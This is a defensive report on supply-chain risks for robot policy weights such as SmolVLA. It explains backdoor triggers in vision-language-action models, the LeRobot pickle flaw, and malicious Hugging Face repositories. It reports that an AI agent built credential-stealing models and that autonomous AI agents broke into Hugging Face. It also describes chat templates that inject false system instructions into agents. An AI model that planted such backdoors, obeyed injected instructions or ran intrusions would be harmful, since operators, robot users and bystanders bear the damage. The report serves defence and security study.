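# Provenance and supply chain assurance for robot foundation model weights

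## What a robot checkpoint contains and what a deployer needs to verify

Supply chain assurance for robot models means establishing where a robot's learned control software came from, who changed it, and whether it contains hidden behaviour that its user never asked for. This software is a robot policy, a model that turns camera images, the robot's own state and usually an instruction into motor commands. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a checkpoint is the saved set of files that holds them. Few people who run a policy trained all of it. Most download a checkpoint from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where anyone can publish, and often fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small dataset such as fifty demonstrations from one arm.

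*Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) argues that this arrangement carries significant risks, some of which attackers have already exploited. An attacker can replace a model with malware, and a publisher can train one with a vulnerable framework or on poisoned data. With a robot, the damage can be physical. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) mentions arms that hit nearby objects, grip fragile ones too hard or move unpredictably toward people.

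### From camera image to motor command

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model and trained to output actions. SmolVLA, which Hugging Face and several partners released in 2025, is a good example because it is small (450 million parameters) and widely copied. *SmolVLA* (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model works.

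The model first converts its inputs into tokens, the vectors that a language model processes. Each camera frame becomes 64 tokens, the instruction becomes text tokens, and the robot's state (for a six-joint arm, six joint positions) becomes a single token. The vision-language backbone runs this sequence through its first 16 language layers and passes the result to the action expert, a smaller network of about 100 million parameters.

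The action expert produces a chunk of 50 future actions at once. It starts from random noise with the same dimensions as a chunk and refines it in ten steps. During training, the developers mix a recorded chunk A with noise ε in some proportion τ, giving τA + (1 − τ)ε, and penalise the expert for errors in predicting the difference ε − A. An expert that predicts this difference well can turn pure noise into a plausible movement.

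In the developers' tests on real arms, the robot executed all 50 actions before the model took a new observation. At 30 commands a second, the robot moves for about 1.7 seconds without responding to new camera images.

### One policy, five links

SmolVLA's supply chain begins with its backbone, Hugging Face's *SmolVLM2-500M-Video-Instruct*. The backbone's repository holds 2.03 GB of weights, a tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and several configuration files. The backbone combines two existing models, the image encoder SigLIP and the language model SmolLM2.

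To build the base policy, Shukor and colleagues kept the backbone frozen and trained the action expert on about 22,900 episodes from 481 datasets that hobbyists and laboratories had uploaded to the hub. Many task descriptions were vague or missing, so the team used another model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, to write new ones. A full account of the policy's origins would therefore have to cover hundreds of uploaders and a second model that is not part of the finished weights. A 2025 snapshot of the public release, Hugging Face's *smolvla_base*, contains a 907 MB weights file, two configuration files and some documentation.

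The next link is the set of demonstrations used for fine-tuning. Hugging Face's official guide, *Finetune SmolVLA*, recommends starting with about 50 recorded episodes, since 25 gave bad results. It also recommends 20,000 training steps, which take roughly four hours on one A100 graphics processor. These requirements are low enough for almost anyone to publish a fine-tuned checkpoint, the fourth link. In August 2026, the hub page for one such checkpoint, BlankHead's *Smolvla_genesis_full*, showed a count of 6,986 models fine-tuned from the base policy.

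Fine-tuned checkpoints can descend from other fine-tuned checkpoints. The hub user weedmo published a configuration file for a policy called smol_4th whose declared parent is smol_3rd. Fine-tuning may also leave much of the model unchanged. Training *SmolVLA HSR V1* updated 99.9 million of the 450 million parameters, so more than three quarters of that policy is what the upstream publishers supplied.

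A checkpoint's declared parent is an unverified claim, though comparing weights can sometimes support it. *SmolVLA across 16 LeRobot datasets and 4 embodiments* (Twu31) explains that its checkpoints are not fine-tunes of smolvla_base. They share 197 bit-identical vision tensors (blocks of weights) with it, and the other 249 differ. The checkpoints and smolvla_base inherited the identical tensors from the same backbone, so such a match shows common ancestry but doesn't identify the direct parent.

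The last link in the supply chain is the robot, here an SO-101, a low-cost 3D-printable arm with six joints. Its calibration matters as much as any file, because the same weights can produce different movements on two arms that are calibrated differently. LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics library, once changed which arm position counts as zero. According to Hugging Face's *Backward compatibility*, older recordings now replay incorrectly unless the user corrects the shoulder and elbow angles by 90 degrees.

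### What arrives besides the weights

| Component | What it sets | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Chunk length, actions executed per observation, which backbone to fetch | Lengthen the blind stretch between observations, or bring in a different backbone |
| Pre- and postprocessing pipelines | Camera names, text handling, conversion of inputs and outputs | Swap two camera views, or edit an input before the model receives it |
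| Normalisation statistics | Scale and offset between the model's numbers and real joint positions | Enlarge, shrink or shift every movement |
| Tokenizer | How the instruction splits into tokens | Deliver the same words to the model as different tokens |
| Model code | The computation itself | Anything, including logic that waits for a particular input |
| Adapter (if there is one) | A small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model | Change behaviour while the base weights stay intact |

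The normalisation statistics are easy to overlook. A policy like SmolVLA outputs standardised numbers, and the software converts each one to a real command by multiplying it by a standard deviation and adding a mean. If someone doubles the standard deviation for the elbow, every elbow command ends up twice as far from the mean. Twu31 reports an accidental case. The standard deviations for the same joint differed forty-fold between two datasets (0.004 and 0.161), and using one dataset's statistics for both ruined the training run.

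LeRobot policies used to store these statistics inside the weights file. Hugging Face explains that they are now in separate files, so checking the weights file alone no longer covers them. File names and sizes may not reveal a change either. In one hub commit, *Upload DataProcessorPipeline*, the uploader replaced the statistics file with another of the same size, 9,248 bytes, and only the hash, a fingerprint computed from the contents, showed the change. Some releases seem to lack the statistics. In *I would like to know the normalization parameters of the base model*, a user who wanted to run another base policy, pi05_base, reported finding weights, a configuration and two processing files but no statistics. The user asked whether statistics from a fine-tuned checkpoint would work, which would add another publisher to the supply chain.

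Some components come from other repositories at load time. In one SmolVLA preprocessing file, *policy_preprocessor*, the fourth of six steps fetches a tokenizer by name from a separate backbone repository, without specifying a version. The loader described in Hugging Face's *Processors* accepts a commit identifier, which pins the pipeline's own files to one version. A deployer who pins these files should check that the tokenizer is pinned too.

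Wrong statistics distort every movement, so an ordinary test has a fair chance of exposing them. Code that acts only under certain conditions is harder to catch, and researchers have studied it mostly outside robotics. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) considers an attacker who alters only the conversation-formatting template bundled with a published language model, then uploads the model with its weights unchanged. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) places hidden behaviour in wrappers, configuration files and metadata, and *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) places it in the model's computation graph. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also lists tokenizers, adapters and repository code as points of attack. A robot's processing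 pipeline seems well suited to the same kind of attack, because it handles every incoming image and every outgoing action.

### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

A backdoor is behaviour implanted in a model that appears only when the input includes a trigger, such as an object on the table, a word in the instruction, or the arm's starting position. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, define the attacker's aim by three conditions. The altered model should behave almost exactly like the clean one when the trigger is absent, output the attacker's chosen action when it is present, and still respond to the trigger with that action after a user has fine-tuned the model on clean data.

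Three rates recur in this research. The clean success rate is the share of trials without a trigger in which the robot completes its task. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that an attacker has altered; at 10%, the rate that Guo and colleagues used in their main experiments, it would mean five demonstrations out of fifty. The attack success rate is the share of triggered trials in which the implanted behaviour occurs, but its exact definition varies between studies. Guo and colleagues count triggered trials in which the attack makes the task fail. *BadVLA* (2025) uses a composite, which Zhou and colleagues adopt:

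ASR = min(1, (1 − triggered success ÷ baseline triggered success) × (clean success ÷ baseline clean success))

The baseline is an unattacked model in the same scene. The composite score excludes failures that would have happened without the attack, and it is lower for attacks that damage normal performance.

### Why a backdoored policy passes its acceptance test

Suppose a warehouse is choosing between two policies for a packing arm, one untampered and one altered to fail whenever a red mug is in view.

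| Scene | Honest policy | Backdoored policy |
|---|---|---|
| Usual scene | 45 of 50 succeed | 44 of 50 succeed |
| Usual scene plus a blue cup | 17 of 20 succeed | 17 of 20 succeed |
| Usual scene plus a red mug | 18 of 20 succeed | 1 of 20 succeeds |

An acceptance test normally covers the top row. A careful tester might add some clutter and get the middle one. Neither separates the two policies, and nobody would think to run the bottom row without already suspecting red mugs. (The bottom row also shows how much the definitions matter: the attack success rate is 95% by simple counting and about 92% by the composite formula.)

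Standard practice makes deployers less likely to discover the trigger by accident. Arm's *Fine-tune SmolVLA for an SO-101 pick-and-place task on an NVIDIA DGX Spark* tells users to keep the cameras, instruction and layout as they were during data collection. This helps the policy work, but it also keeps unfamiliar objects out of the test. The example evaluation in Hugging Face's guide records ten rollouts, or complete attempts at a task. If the trigger appears by chance in one rollout out of a hundred, ten rollouts will miss it about 90% of the time and fifty will miss it about 60% of the time. A 95% chance of encountering it at least once requires roughly 300 rollouts. Even then, a single failure would be hard to notice in a policy that already fails one time in eight.

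Published test results may not exist at all. araycn's *smolvla_base_libero* comes with a declared parent, a dataset and training settings, but no evaluation results.

### Three separate questions

"Is this checkpoint safe?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

- Does loading the files run hostile code? This is a matter of file formats and loading software. The attack, if there is one, hits the computer before the robot moves, and some file formats rule out whole classes of it.
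- Are these the files that the named publisher released? Hashes and signatures address this one. pravsels's *smolvla_busybox_buttons_25k*, for instance, includes a manifest of SHA-256 hashes. It will expose a corrupted download, but it sits in the same repository as the weights, so anyone who can replace the weights can replace the manifest too. A deployer needs to get the hash, or the key that verifies a signature, by some other route.
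- Does the learned function contain a trigger? Here the evidence has to come from the training process, the weights or the robot's behaviour.

A good answer to one of these questions provides very little evidence about the others. A file that contains only numbers can load safely and still encode a backdoor, and a publisher can sign a backdoored policy as easily as a clean one. The third question should also cover the processing pipeline, because a conditional rule there affects the arm in the same way as one in the weights.

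### Who could plant a backdoor

The demonstration supplier has the least access. Guo and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter training data but knows nothing about the victim's model and cannot interfere with training. A variant in *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a study of software agents, does not require access to the dataset, because the attacker plants the trigger in the environment where somebody else is recording, and those recordings carry the poisoned examples into the data.

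A base-model publisher controls every weight before release. In the scenario Zhou and colleagues describe, the publisher never sees the user's data and cannot change the model after release, so the backdoor has to survive whatever fine-tuning the user does. A backdoor planted by a fine-tuning service does not have to survive further training if the customer deploys the model as delivered. *BadVLA* describes an outsourced trainer who can add crafted examples and change the training objective or the optimisation, but not the architecture or the deployment.

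An attacker who hijacks a publisher's hub account can replace the weights, the statistics or the processing files under a name that people already trust, without taking part in training. In slides for their position paper, Meiklejohn and colleagues list attack points that open models share with ordinary software packages, including the upload of a modified package and the compromise of the registry that hosts it.

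Of these four, an authenticity check is designed to stop only the hijacker. The base-model publisher and the fine-tuning service deliver genuine files, which would pass the check. If the demonstrations were poisoned, the deployer may well have trained the backdoored checkpoint in-house and signed it itself.

The trigger must also appear while the robot is at work. Guo and colleagues use a starting arm position as the trigger and imagine a maintenance technician setting the joints to it during routine calibration. Zhou and colleagues use objects such as a blue mug, which an employee uninvolved in the attack could leave on the table.

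## The LeRobot flaw: how loading or serving a policy can run hostile code

An attacker who can run code on the computer that hosts a policy does not need a trigger. In April 2026 Valentin Lobstein, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, published details of a flaw that allowed this in LeRobot, the library used to train and run SmolVLA. The flaw, listed publicly as CVE-2026-25874, affects the part of LeRobot that lets a robot use a policy running on another machine.

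### A robot and its policy on separate machines

Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Inference* reports that SmolVLA uses about 2 GB of memory and PI0, a larger VLA, uses 14 GB. A small robot's onboard computer may be too weak to run either model well, so LeRobot offers two programs that split the work. The robot client runs beside the arm, sends camera images and joint positions to the policy server, and carries out the actions it receives. The policy server runs the model, usually on a machine with a better graphics processor.

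The split also removes pauses. In the simpler arrangement, the robot stands idle while the policy computes the next chunk of actions, as Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* (2025) explains. With a separate server, the arm can carry out one chunk while the server computes the next. *Async Inference*, a guide from the robot maker Trossen Robotics, recommends this setup for slow VLAs, including SmolVLA.

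The server starts without a policy loaded. When a client connects, its first message specifies the policy type and the checkpoint to load. The client then streams observations, and the server returns actions. The messages travel over gRPC, a common framework for calling functions on another machine, and the affected versions of LeRobot serialized the message contents with pickle.

### Why reading a pickle can run code

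Pickle is Python's built-in way of turning objects into bytes and back. Python objects can have almost any structure, so a pickle holds instructions for rebuilding the object instead of a plain description of it. Software that reads a pickle is in effect an interpreter for a small programming language, as SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-25874* explains, and that language can call Python functions with arguments the sender chooses. Pickles ordinarily use these calls to rebuild harmless objects, but an attacker can use them to run commands on the host.

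LeRobot's server checked that the object it received was a policy configuration only after unpickling it, when any code in the message had already run. Python's documentation warns against unpickling untrusted data. Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for risky calls, would normally have flagged the unpickling calls, but comments in the LeRobot source suppressed the warnings.

The server did not check that messages came from the robot. It required no password, key or certificate, and the connection did not use TLS, the standard encryption for network traffic. gRPC supports authentication and encryption, but developers have to switch them on. According to NVD (2026), the US National Vulnerability Database, anyone who could reach the server over the network could run arbitrary code on it.

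The robot's side was vulnerable too, because the client unpickled the actions that the server returned. An attacker who compromised one server could therefore take over the computer controlling every arm that connected to it. Because the connection was not encrypted, someone between the two machines could also have altered a genuine message in transit.

A robot's exposure depended on its network. The example commands in Hugging Face's guide tie the server to an address that only the same machine can reach, so anyone running the two programs on separate machines has to open the server to a network. SecureLayer7 says this is usually a private network on which operators assume they can trust everyone. As of late August 2026, the guide still showed no authentication or encryption setting and gave no security warning.

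Drawing on an analysis by the security company Resecurity, The Hacker News (2026) reports that an intruder could steal credentials and model files, move to other machines on the network, corrupt models, or sabotage operations in ways that endanger people near the robot.

### Severity, disclosure and the uncertain fix

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on version 4.0 of the standard severity scale and 9.8 on the older version 3, both of which count as critical. The flaw affects LeRobot versions up to and including 0.5.1, and Lobstein confirmed the attack on 0.4.3.

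MITRE's catalogue entry, *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), includes a 24 April assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which judged that attackers could automate the attack and gain total control of the target. CISA recorded a public proof of concept but did not record active exploitation.

A researcher using the name chenpinji reported the problem to the LeRobot team in December 2025, before Lobstein did, according to The Hacker News. The team acknowledged the risk in January and said this part of the code needed an almost complete rewrite. Steven Palma, the project's tech lead, said LeRobot had so far been "primarily a research and prototyping tool", so deployment security had not been a strong focus. VulnCheck reserved an identifier on 6 February. MITRE gives 27 February as the date the flaw became public, and the full entry followed on 23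 April. There was still no fix then, but the developers planned one for version 0.6.0.

Hugging Face released LeRobot 0.6.0 on 7 July, but the public evidence does not establish whether it included the fix. The announcement, Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), mentions neither the flaw nor a repair, but it refers to hundreds of bug fixes without listing them, so the omission is weak evidence either way. Nine days after the release, an updated entry in the open vulnerability database OSV, *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), listed nine affected releases from 0.3.2 to 0.5.1 and named no fixed version. The "up to 0.5.1" limit does not show that 0.6.0 is safe, because VulnCheck set it in April, more than two months before 0.6.0 came out.

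A deployer can check whether an installed copy of LeRobot has the developers' fix by inspecting its code. According to SecureLayer7, the developers removed pickle from both programs and replaced it with JSON, a plain text format, for settings and safetensors for arrays of numbers. If the asynchronous inference code still unpickles network messages, that copy lacks the fix.

Some users may stay on a vulnerable version because the 0.6.0 release dropped support for GR00T N1.5, an NVIDIA robot model, and the announcement advises anyone who still needs it to stay on 0.5.1. Automated warnings may also have missed the problem. GCVE's *GHSA-F7VJ-73PM-M822* (2026) reproduces GitHub's advisory as it stood in April, when it was unreviewed and listed no affected packages. A scanner that relied on that list would not have flagged an installed copy of LeRobot.

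Replacing pickle would also not add authentication, since SecureLayer7 describes only a change to the message format. If nothing else changed, a stranger who reached the server could still tell it which checkpoint to load, and someone impersonating the server could still send a robot valid but dangerous actions. A policy server therefore needs an authenticated, encrypted connection whatever version it runs.

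### Code that arrives with a checkpoint

The LeRobot flaw was in the messages between two machines, so safe packaging of the weights by the publisher did not protect against it. A downloaded checkpoint can also contain its own code.

| What the checkpoint contains | When code could run | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in a pickle file | While the software opens the file | Use another format, or a reader that restricts function calls |
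| Custom Python files | While the library builds the model, or later when it runs | Leave `trust_remote_code` off, or review the files and pin their version |
| A template in a GGUF file | Each time the software formats a conversation | Confine the template and inspect its text |
| Weights in a safetensors file | Never, unless the reader itself has a flaw | Keep the reader up to date |

PyTorch, the library LeRobot runs on, traditionally saved weights as pickles, so opening an old checkpoint can run code hidden in it, just as reading a hostile message can. By default, recent versions of PyTorch restrict which functions such a file can call. This lowers the risk, but a user can turn the restriction off to load an old file.

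When a publisher invents a model design that the standard library doesn't include, the repository can supply the missing Python code. The `trust_remote_code` setting controls whether the library runs it. When the setting is on, the publisher's code runs with the user's own permissions, and the library does not check whether it is malicious.

GGUF is a popular file format for running language models on ordinary computers. A GGUF file holds the model's weights and descriptive data, which can include a chat template, a short script that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. Templates can contain conditions and loops. Good software stops them from running system commands, but they can still rewrite the model's input when a particular phrase appears. The attack in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, discussed above, works this way. LeRobot saves its policies as safetensors,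 so in robotics this risk mainly affects systems that use a separate language model to plan tasks.

Hugging Face created safetensors because of the dangers of pickle. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists each tensor's name, data type, shape and position, and the rest of the file contains the tensors' numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so a loader that follows it has nothing to execute.

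It does not constrain the values of those numbers or affect the other files in the repository. Flaws that researchers disclosed in 2026 show that a configuration file can be enough to run hostile code.

### Model repositories that bypassed the user's refusal

Leaving `trust_remote_code` off should stop a repository from running its own Python. Researchers found several ways around that setting in two Hugging Face libraries: transformers, which loads language and vision-language models, and diffusers, which loads image and video generators.

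| Flaw | Affected versions | What went wrong | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | transformers before 5.3.0 | A configuration file could make the library download and run code | Critical |
| CVE-2026-5241 | transformers 5.2.0 | A model's configuration overrode the user's refusal | 7.7 |
| CVE-2026-44827 | diffusers before 0.38.0 | The check missed a file that the loader then ran | 8.8 |
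| CVE-2026-45804 | diffusers before 0.38.0 | The repository could change between the check and the load | 7.5 |
| CVE-2026-44513 | diffusers before 0.38.0 | Three loading routes avoided the check | 8.8 |

CVE-2026-4372 is probably the most relevant to robots, because many VLAs use a backbone that the Transformers library can load. Pluto Security disclosed it on 4 June. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) reports that a standard loading command triggered the attack, even at organisations that followed Hugging Face's security guidance. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372*, the configuration file pointed to a second repository that the attacker controlled, and the library ran Python from there with the user's full permissions and no visible sign.

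Accounts differ on how far back the flaw goes. *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (Tarre, 2026) gives Pluto's range as 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, while INCIBE includes every version before 5.3.0. A policy that fetches its backbone through an affected version could expose the robot's computer even if the policy's own repository is clean.

The other transformers flaw in the table involves LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. OSV's *Policy Bypass in LightGlue Nested Config Resolution in huggingface/transformers* (2026) explains that the library took the trust setting from the downloaded configuration instead of from the user, so the publisher could give consent on the user's behalf.

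Gal Zaban and Ido Shani of Zafran Security reported the diffusers flaws. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) puts the library's installations at around 200,000 a day. All three flaws arose because diffusers checked for custom code at one stage and loaded it at another. CVE-2026-44827 arose from a difference in how the two stages handled a filename. CVE-2026-45804 depended on timing. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a window of about 0.3 seconds, open only when the user had no stored copy of the model. Pinning the download to one commit should close that window.

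GCVE (2026) traces CVE-2026-44513 to a check that was inside the download step, so any route that skipped the download, such as loading from a local copy, also skipped the check. The flaw would therefore have applied to a company that mirrors public models on its own servers, a practice it might have considered safer. Hugging Face fixed all three in diffusers 0.38.0 on 1 May by moving the check to the point where the library loads the code.

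CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) describes a later, milder flaw in which transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 could save a repository's Python file to disk before asking the user for permission. If the user refused, the code did not run, but the file stayed on the disk, and a later load that the user trusted might use it. No patch was available on 1 September, and CERT/CC advised users to inspect or clear the folder where the library stores such files.

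None of these disclosures demonstrates an attack on a robot, and a robot's exposure depends on which loading functions its policy calls. However, criminals have used public model repositories to spread malware.

### What a safe loader settles

A deployer can get good evidence that loading a checkpoint won't run hostile code by accepting only safetensors weights, refusing custom Python, keeping the libraries up to date and opening new files on an isolated machine that holds no valuable credentials. The isolation matters because a refusal setting can fail, as it did repeatedly in 2026. In comments to Mascellino, Jeremy Powell, security chief at the software company Sumo Logic, recommended similar measures, including limits on outgoing connections and separation between parts of the network. These measures limit the damage even from a loader flaw that nobody has found yet.

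Loading a policy safely does not show that its learned behaviour is safe. The two policies in the warehouse example could have files with identical tensor names, shapes and number types, and a safetensors reader would load both correctly. The backdoored policy runs no forbidden code, even when a red mug comes into view. It performs the same kind of arithmetic as the clean policy and sends its motor commands through the same channel.

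A compromised computer undermines any evidence about the weights. An intruder on the policy server could replace the checkpoint after the deployer has verified it, or leave the checkpoint alone and alter the actions before they reach the arm.

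## Malicious repositories on Hugging Face, 2025 to 2026

In the cases that researchers documented in 2025 and 2026, attackers who published malware on Hugging Face used pickle files, scripts that the user ran by hand, custom Python and chat templates. They mostly did not need loader flaws like the ones above. None of these cases involved a robot policy, but they matter to robot operators because policies come from the same hub and go through the same scanners.

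### Two models that got past the scanner

In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face that contained hostile code, and named the technique nullifAI. Both were PyTorch files containing a pickle that opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker issue commands.

Hugging Face checks pickles with Picklescan, which searches them for calls to functions it lists as dangerous. Picklescan flagged neither model, probably in part because the files were compressed with 7z instead of ZIP, the usual format for PyTorch files. PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them for the same reason.

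The pickles were also broken just after the malicious code. Picklescan checked that a file was valid before searching it, so a broken file produced an error but no warning. Python does not check first, so it ran the attacker's code before reaching the broken part. ReversingLabs confirmed this with a harmless pickle that wrote a text file. Picklescan flagged the intact version but missed a damaged one, which still wrote the file.

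The two models did not imitate popular ones, and ReversingLabs thought they looked like a trial of the method. Anyone who opened them would have seen no warning. Hugging Face has since changed Picklescan to handle broken files, but its reliance on a list of dangerous functions is harder to fix. Researchers at Checkmarx had found functions that could run code and were not on the list.

### Names that people already trusted

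Later attackers put more effort into looking legitimate. On 7 May 2026 HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter that posed as OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository's description copied OpenAI's almost exactly, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

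The script printed fake training output so that it looked like a normal loader. A function whose name suggested a file integrity check then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it. Because the command was on another site, the attacker could change the malware without touching the repository. On Windows, the attack ran a program that stole browser passwords, session cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and login keys for other machines. On Linux and macOS, it failed silently.

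The repository reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes, though HiddenLayer considers both figures almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The real number of victims is unknown. HiddenLayer also found six repositories with a nearly identical script under another account, all uploaded on 24 April, 13 days before the discovery.

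A rule to accept only safetensors weights would not have stopped this attack, because the user started the script. Checking which account published the model would have helped, because OpenAI's name appeared in the description, where the publisher can write anything, but not in the account name.

Some fakes are much cruder. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a repository that was presented as a version of Qwen2, a language model from China. It had no weights, only a 10.2 KB pickle file that opened a reverse shell to a rented server in Singapore. The SmolVLA weights file is about 90,000 times larger. The repository had 108 downloads. When halaali198 found it on 30 March 2026, some of the hub's scanners had returned "No issue" and the rest had not yet processed it. In October 2026, Pluto Security also reported fake Qwen2 models on the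 hub.

### Malware from an AI agent

In November 2026 the software security company JFrog traced a set of credential-stealing models to an AI agent. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's report. On 24 November a new account published what it called a tuned version of Llama 3.2, Meta's language model. The repository had three routes for running its code:

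- custom Python files, which run only if the user has turned `trust_remote_code` on
- two pickle files, which PyTorch 2.6 and later block by default
- a chat template that tried to escape its restricted environment, which the transformers library prevents but some other model servers do not

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine. The code sent the agent's API key, database password and task list to Hugging Face, where JFrog could read them. JFrog learned from them that the attacker was ARTEX, an offensive security agent running on GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

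Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a supposed Mistral model with no weights. The hub showed no warning because there was no pickle file to inspect. This version searched for model folders and database settings that suggest a particular model-serving platform.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the code had reached a real victim. A deployer who followed the loading rules in the previous section would have been safe from all three routes. ThreatRoundup also suggests letting a machine download from Hugging Face but not upload to it, which suits a robot's policy server. The malware sent stolen data to a repository on the hub, and that traffic could easily pass as normal on a machine that regularly fetches models.

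Credential theft can also compromise model weights. A robotics laboratory's workstation may store an access token for publishing to the hub, and anyone who steals it can replace the laboratory's policies under its real name. This is the account hijacking described earlier.

### Models that became dangerous after upload

The security project Malspark ran the largest search so far, reported in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026). It scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. All five were language models in the GGUF format, from two accounts.

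The first account, Mir2k, offered two "uncensored" models, meaning versions with their refusals removed. Each file had a Windows remote-control program attached after the last tensor. Loading software reads only the parts of a GGUF file that its header lists, so the model ran normally and the attached program stayed inactive. A program can't be hidden this way in a safetensors file, because the loader rejects any file whose declared tensors don't exactly fill its data section.

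ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that Mir2k created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected to be released soon. The two with real uploads had clean chat templates at first, but on 26 November Mir2k replaced both templates with ones that told the model to open every reply with a line of code. A user who pasted that line into a Windows command window would extract the hidden program and start it.

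A reviewer who read the template on 25 November would have found nothing wrong with it. Pinning a download to a reviewed commit would have kept out the later template but not the hidden program, which was in the file from the start.

The second account, timdedid, published three identical models that targeted AI agents with command-line access. When the user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script. The script was no longer available, so its purpose is unknown.

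Among the models in these incidents, timdedid's are the most similar to the backdoors that a robot operator has to worry about, because a trigger activates them. But the trigger is a line of readable text in the template, so Düzgün's scanner can find it without running the model and rebuild the file without it, leaving the weights unchanged. The scanner could not find a trigger learned in training this way, because it would not appear as text in the template.

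The company Pillar Security gave Hugging Face an early warning about this method in June 2025, when it reported poisoned templates to Hugging Face and the developer of LM Studio, a program for running models locally. According to TechIntelPro, neither classed the problem as a direct vulnerability, and both left users to vet models.

Removing a model from Hugging Face does not remove copies hosted elsewhere. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found all five repositories disabled on 29 November, but a file identical to one of timdedid's was still available from Ollama, another model distributor, where it had 173 downloads.

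| Repositories | What the user trusted | Where the attack was | Time online |
|---|---|---|---|
| nullifAI pair | The lack of a scanner warning | Start of a broken pickle | Start unknown; removed within 24 hours of the report |
| Fake Qwen2 | The Qwen2 name | Pickle with no weights | Three days |
| Fake Privacy Filter | OpenAI's name and the trending list | Script that fetched malware | Topped the trending list in under 18 hours; removed by 8 May |
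| ARTEX agent's 13 | Llama and Mistral names | Python files, pickles, template | Less than a day |
| Mir2k's two | An uncensored version of a known model | End of the weights file, plus template | Three to seven days |
| timdedid's three | An uncensored version of a known model | Template | Start unknown; disabled by 29 November |

Outside researchers found every repository in the table. The table probably understates how much the hub's own checks catch, since an upload that Hugging Face blocks immediately is unlikely to make the news. The times online also skew short, because a malicious repository that nobody has noticed has no removal date.

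### Abandoned account names

An outsider can also take over the address of a genuine model. A model's address on the hub consists of an account name and a model name, and most loading code needs only this address. In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated that outsiders could re-register the names of deleted accounts and upload different models at the old addresses. Any program that still requested the old model would then receive the new one. The team used this method to run its own code on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offered models from the hub.

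Robot policies depend on many small accounts. SmolVLA's backbone belongs to Hugging Face, which is unlikely to delete its account, but thousands of fine-tuned versions belong to students, hobbyists and laboratories. If one of these owners leaves the hub, every configuration file that names their checkpoint as a parent or component still points to the old address.

Pinning the commit is a good defence here because a commit's identifier depends on its contents. A new owner's replacement would have a different identifier, so the download would fail. A deployer can also keep a private copy of every file a policy fetches and check its hash before each installation. Neither measure helps with a first download, when the deployer has no earlier version to compare it with.

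### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026 attackers broke into Hugging Face itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the intrusion from start to finish. Hugging Face did not know at first which model powered the agents, but OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were involved, as Fortune (2026) reports.

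The attack began with a malicious dataset. It exploited two weaknesses in Hugging Face's automatic processing of uploaded datasets to run code on one of the company's machines. The agents then gained wider control of that machine, collected credentials for cloud services and internal systems, and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face later recovered a log of more than 17,000 events.

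The company found that the intruders had accessed some internal datasets and several service credentials. It reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (hosted demonstration apps), and said it had verified that its container images and published software packages were clean.

Hugging Face's claim about its own software is stronger than its claim about the models. It says that it verified the software, but for the models it says only that it found no evidence of tampering, and nobody outside the company can easily check more than three million repositories. Hugging Face later found no unauthorised change that had shipped through its software supply chain, and no database writes from the machines it examined. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that these later findings do not establish that the intruders lacked the ability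 to make changes.

Large-scale tampering with models still seems unlikely. Hugging Face investigated in detail and published a longer technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July 2026. A deployer who needs more certainty about a particular policy can compare the current file with a copy or hash from before July. Without either, the deployer has to rely on Hugging Face's investigation.

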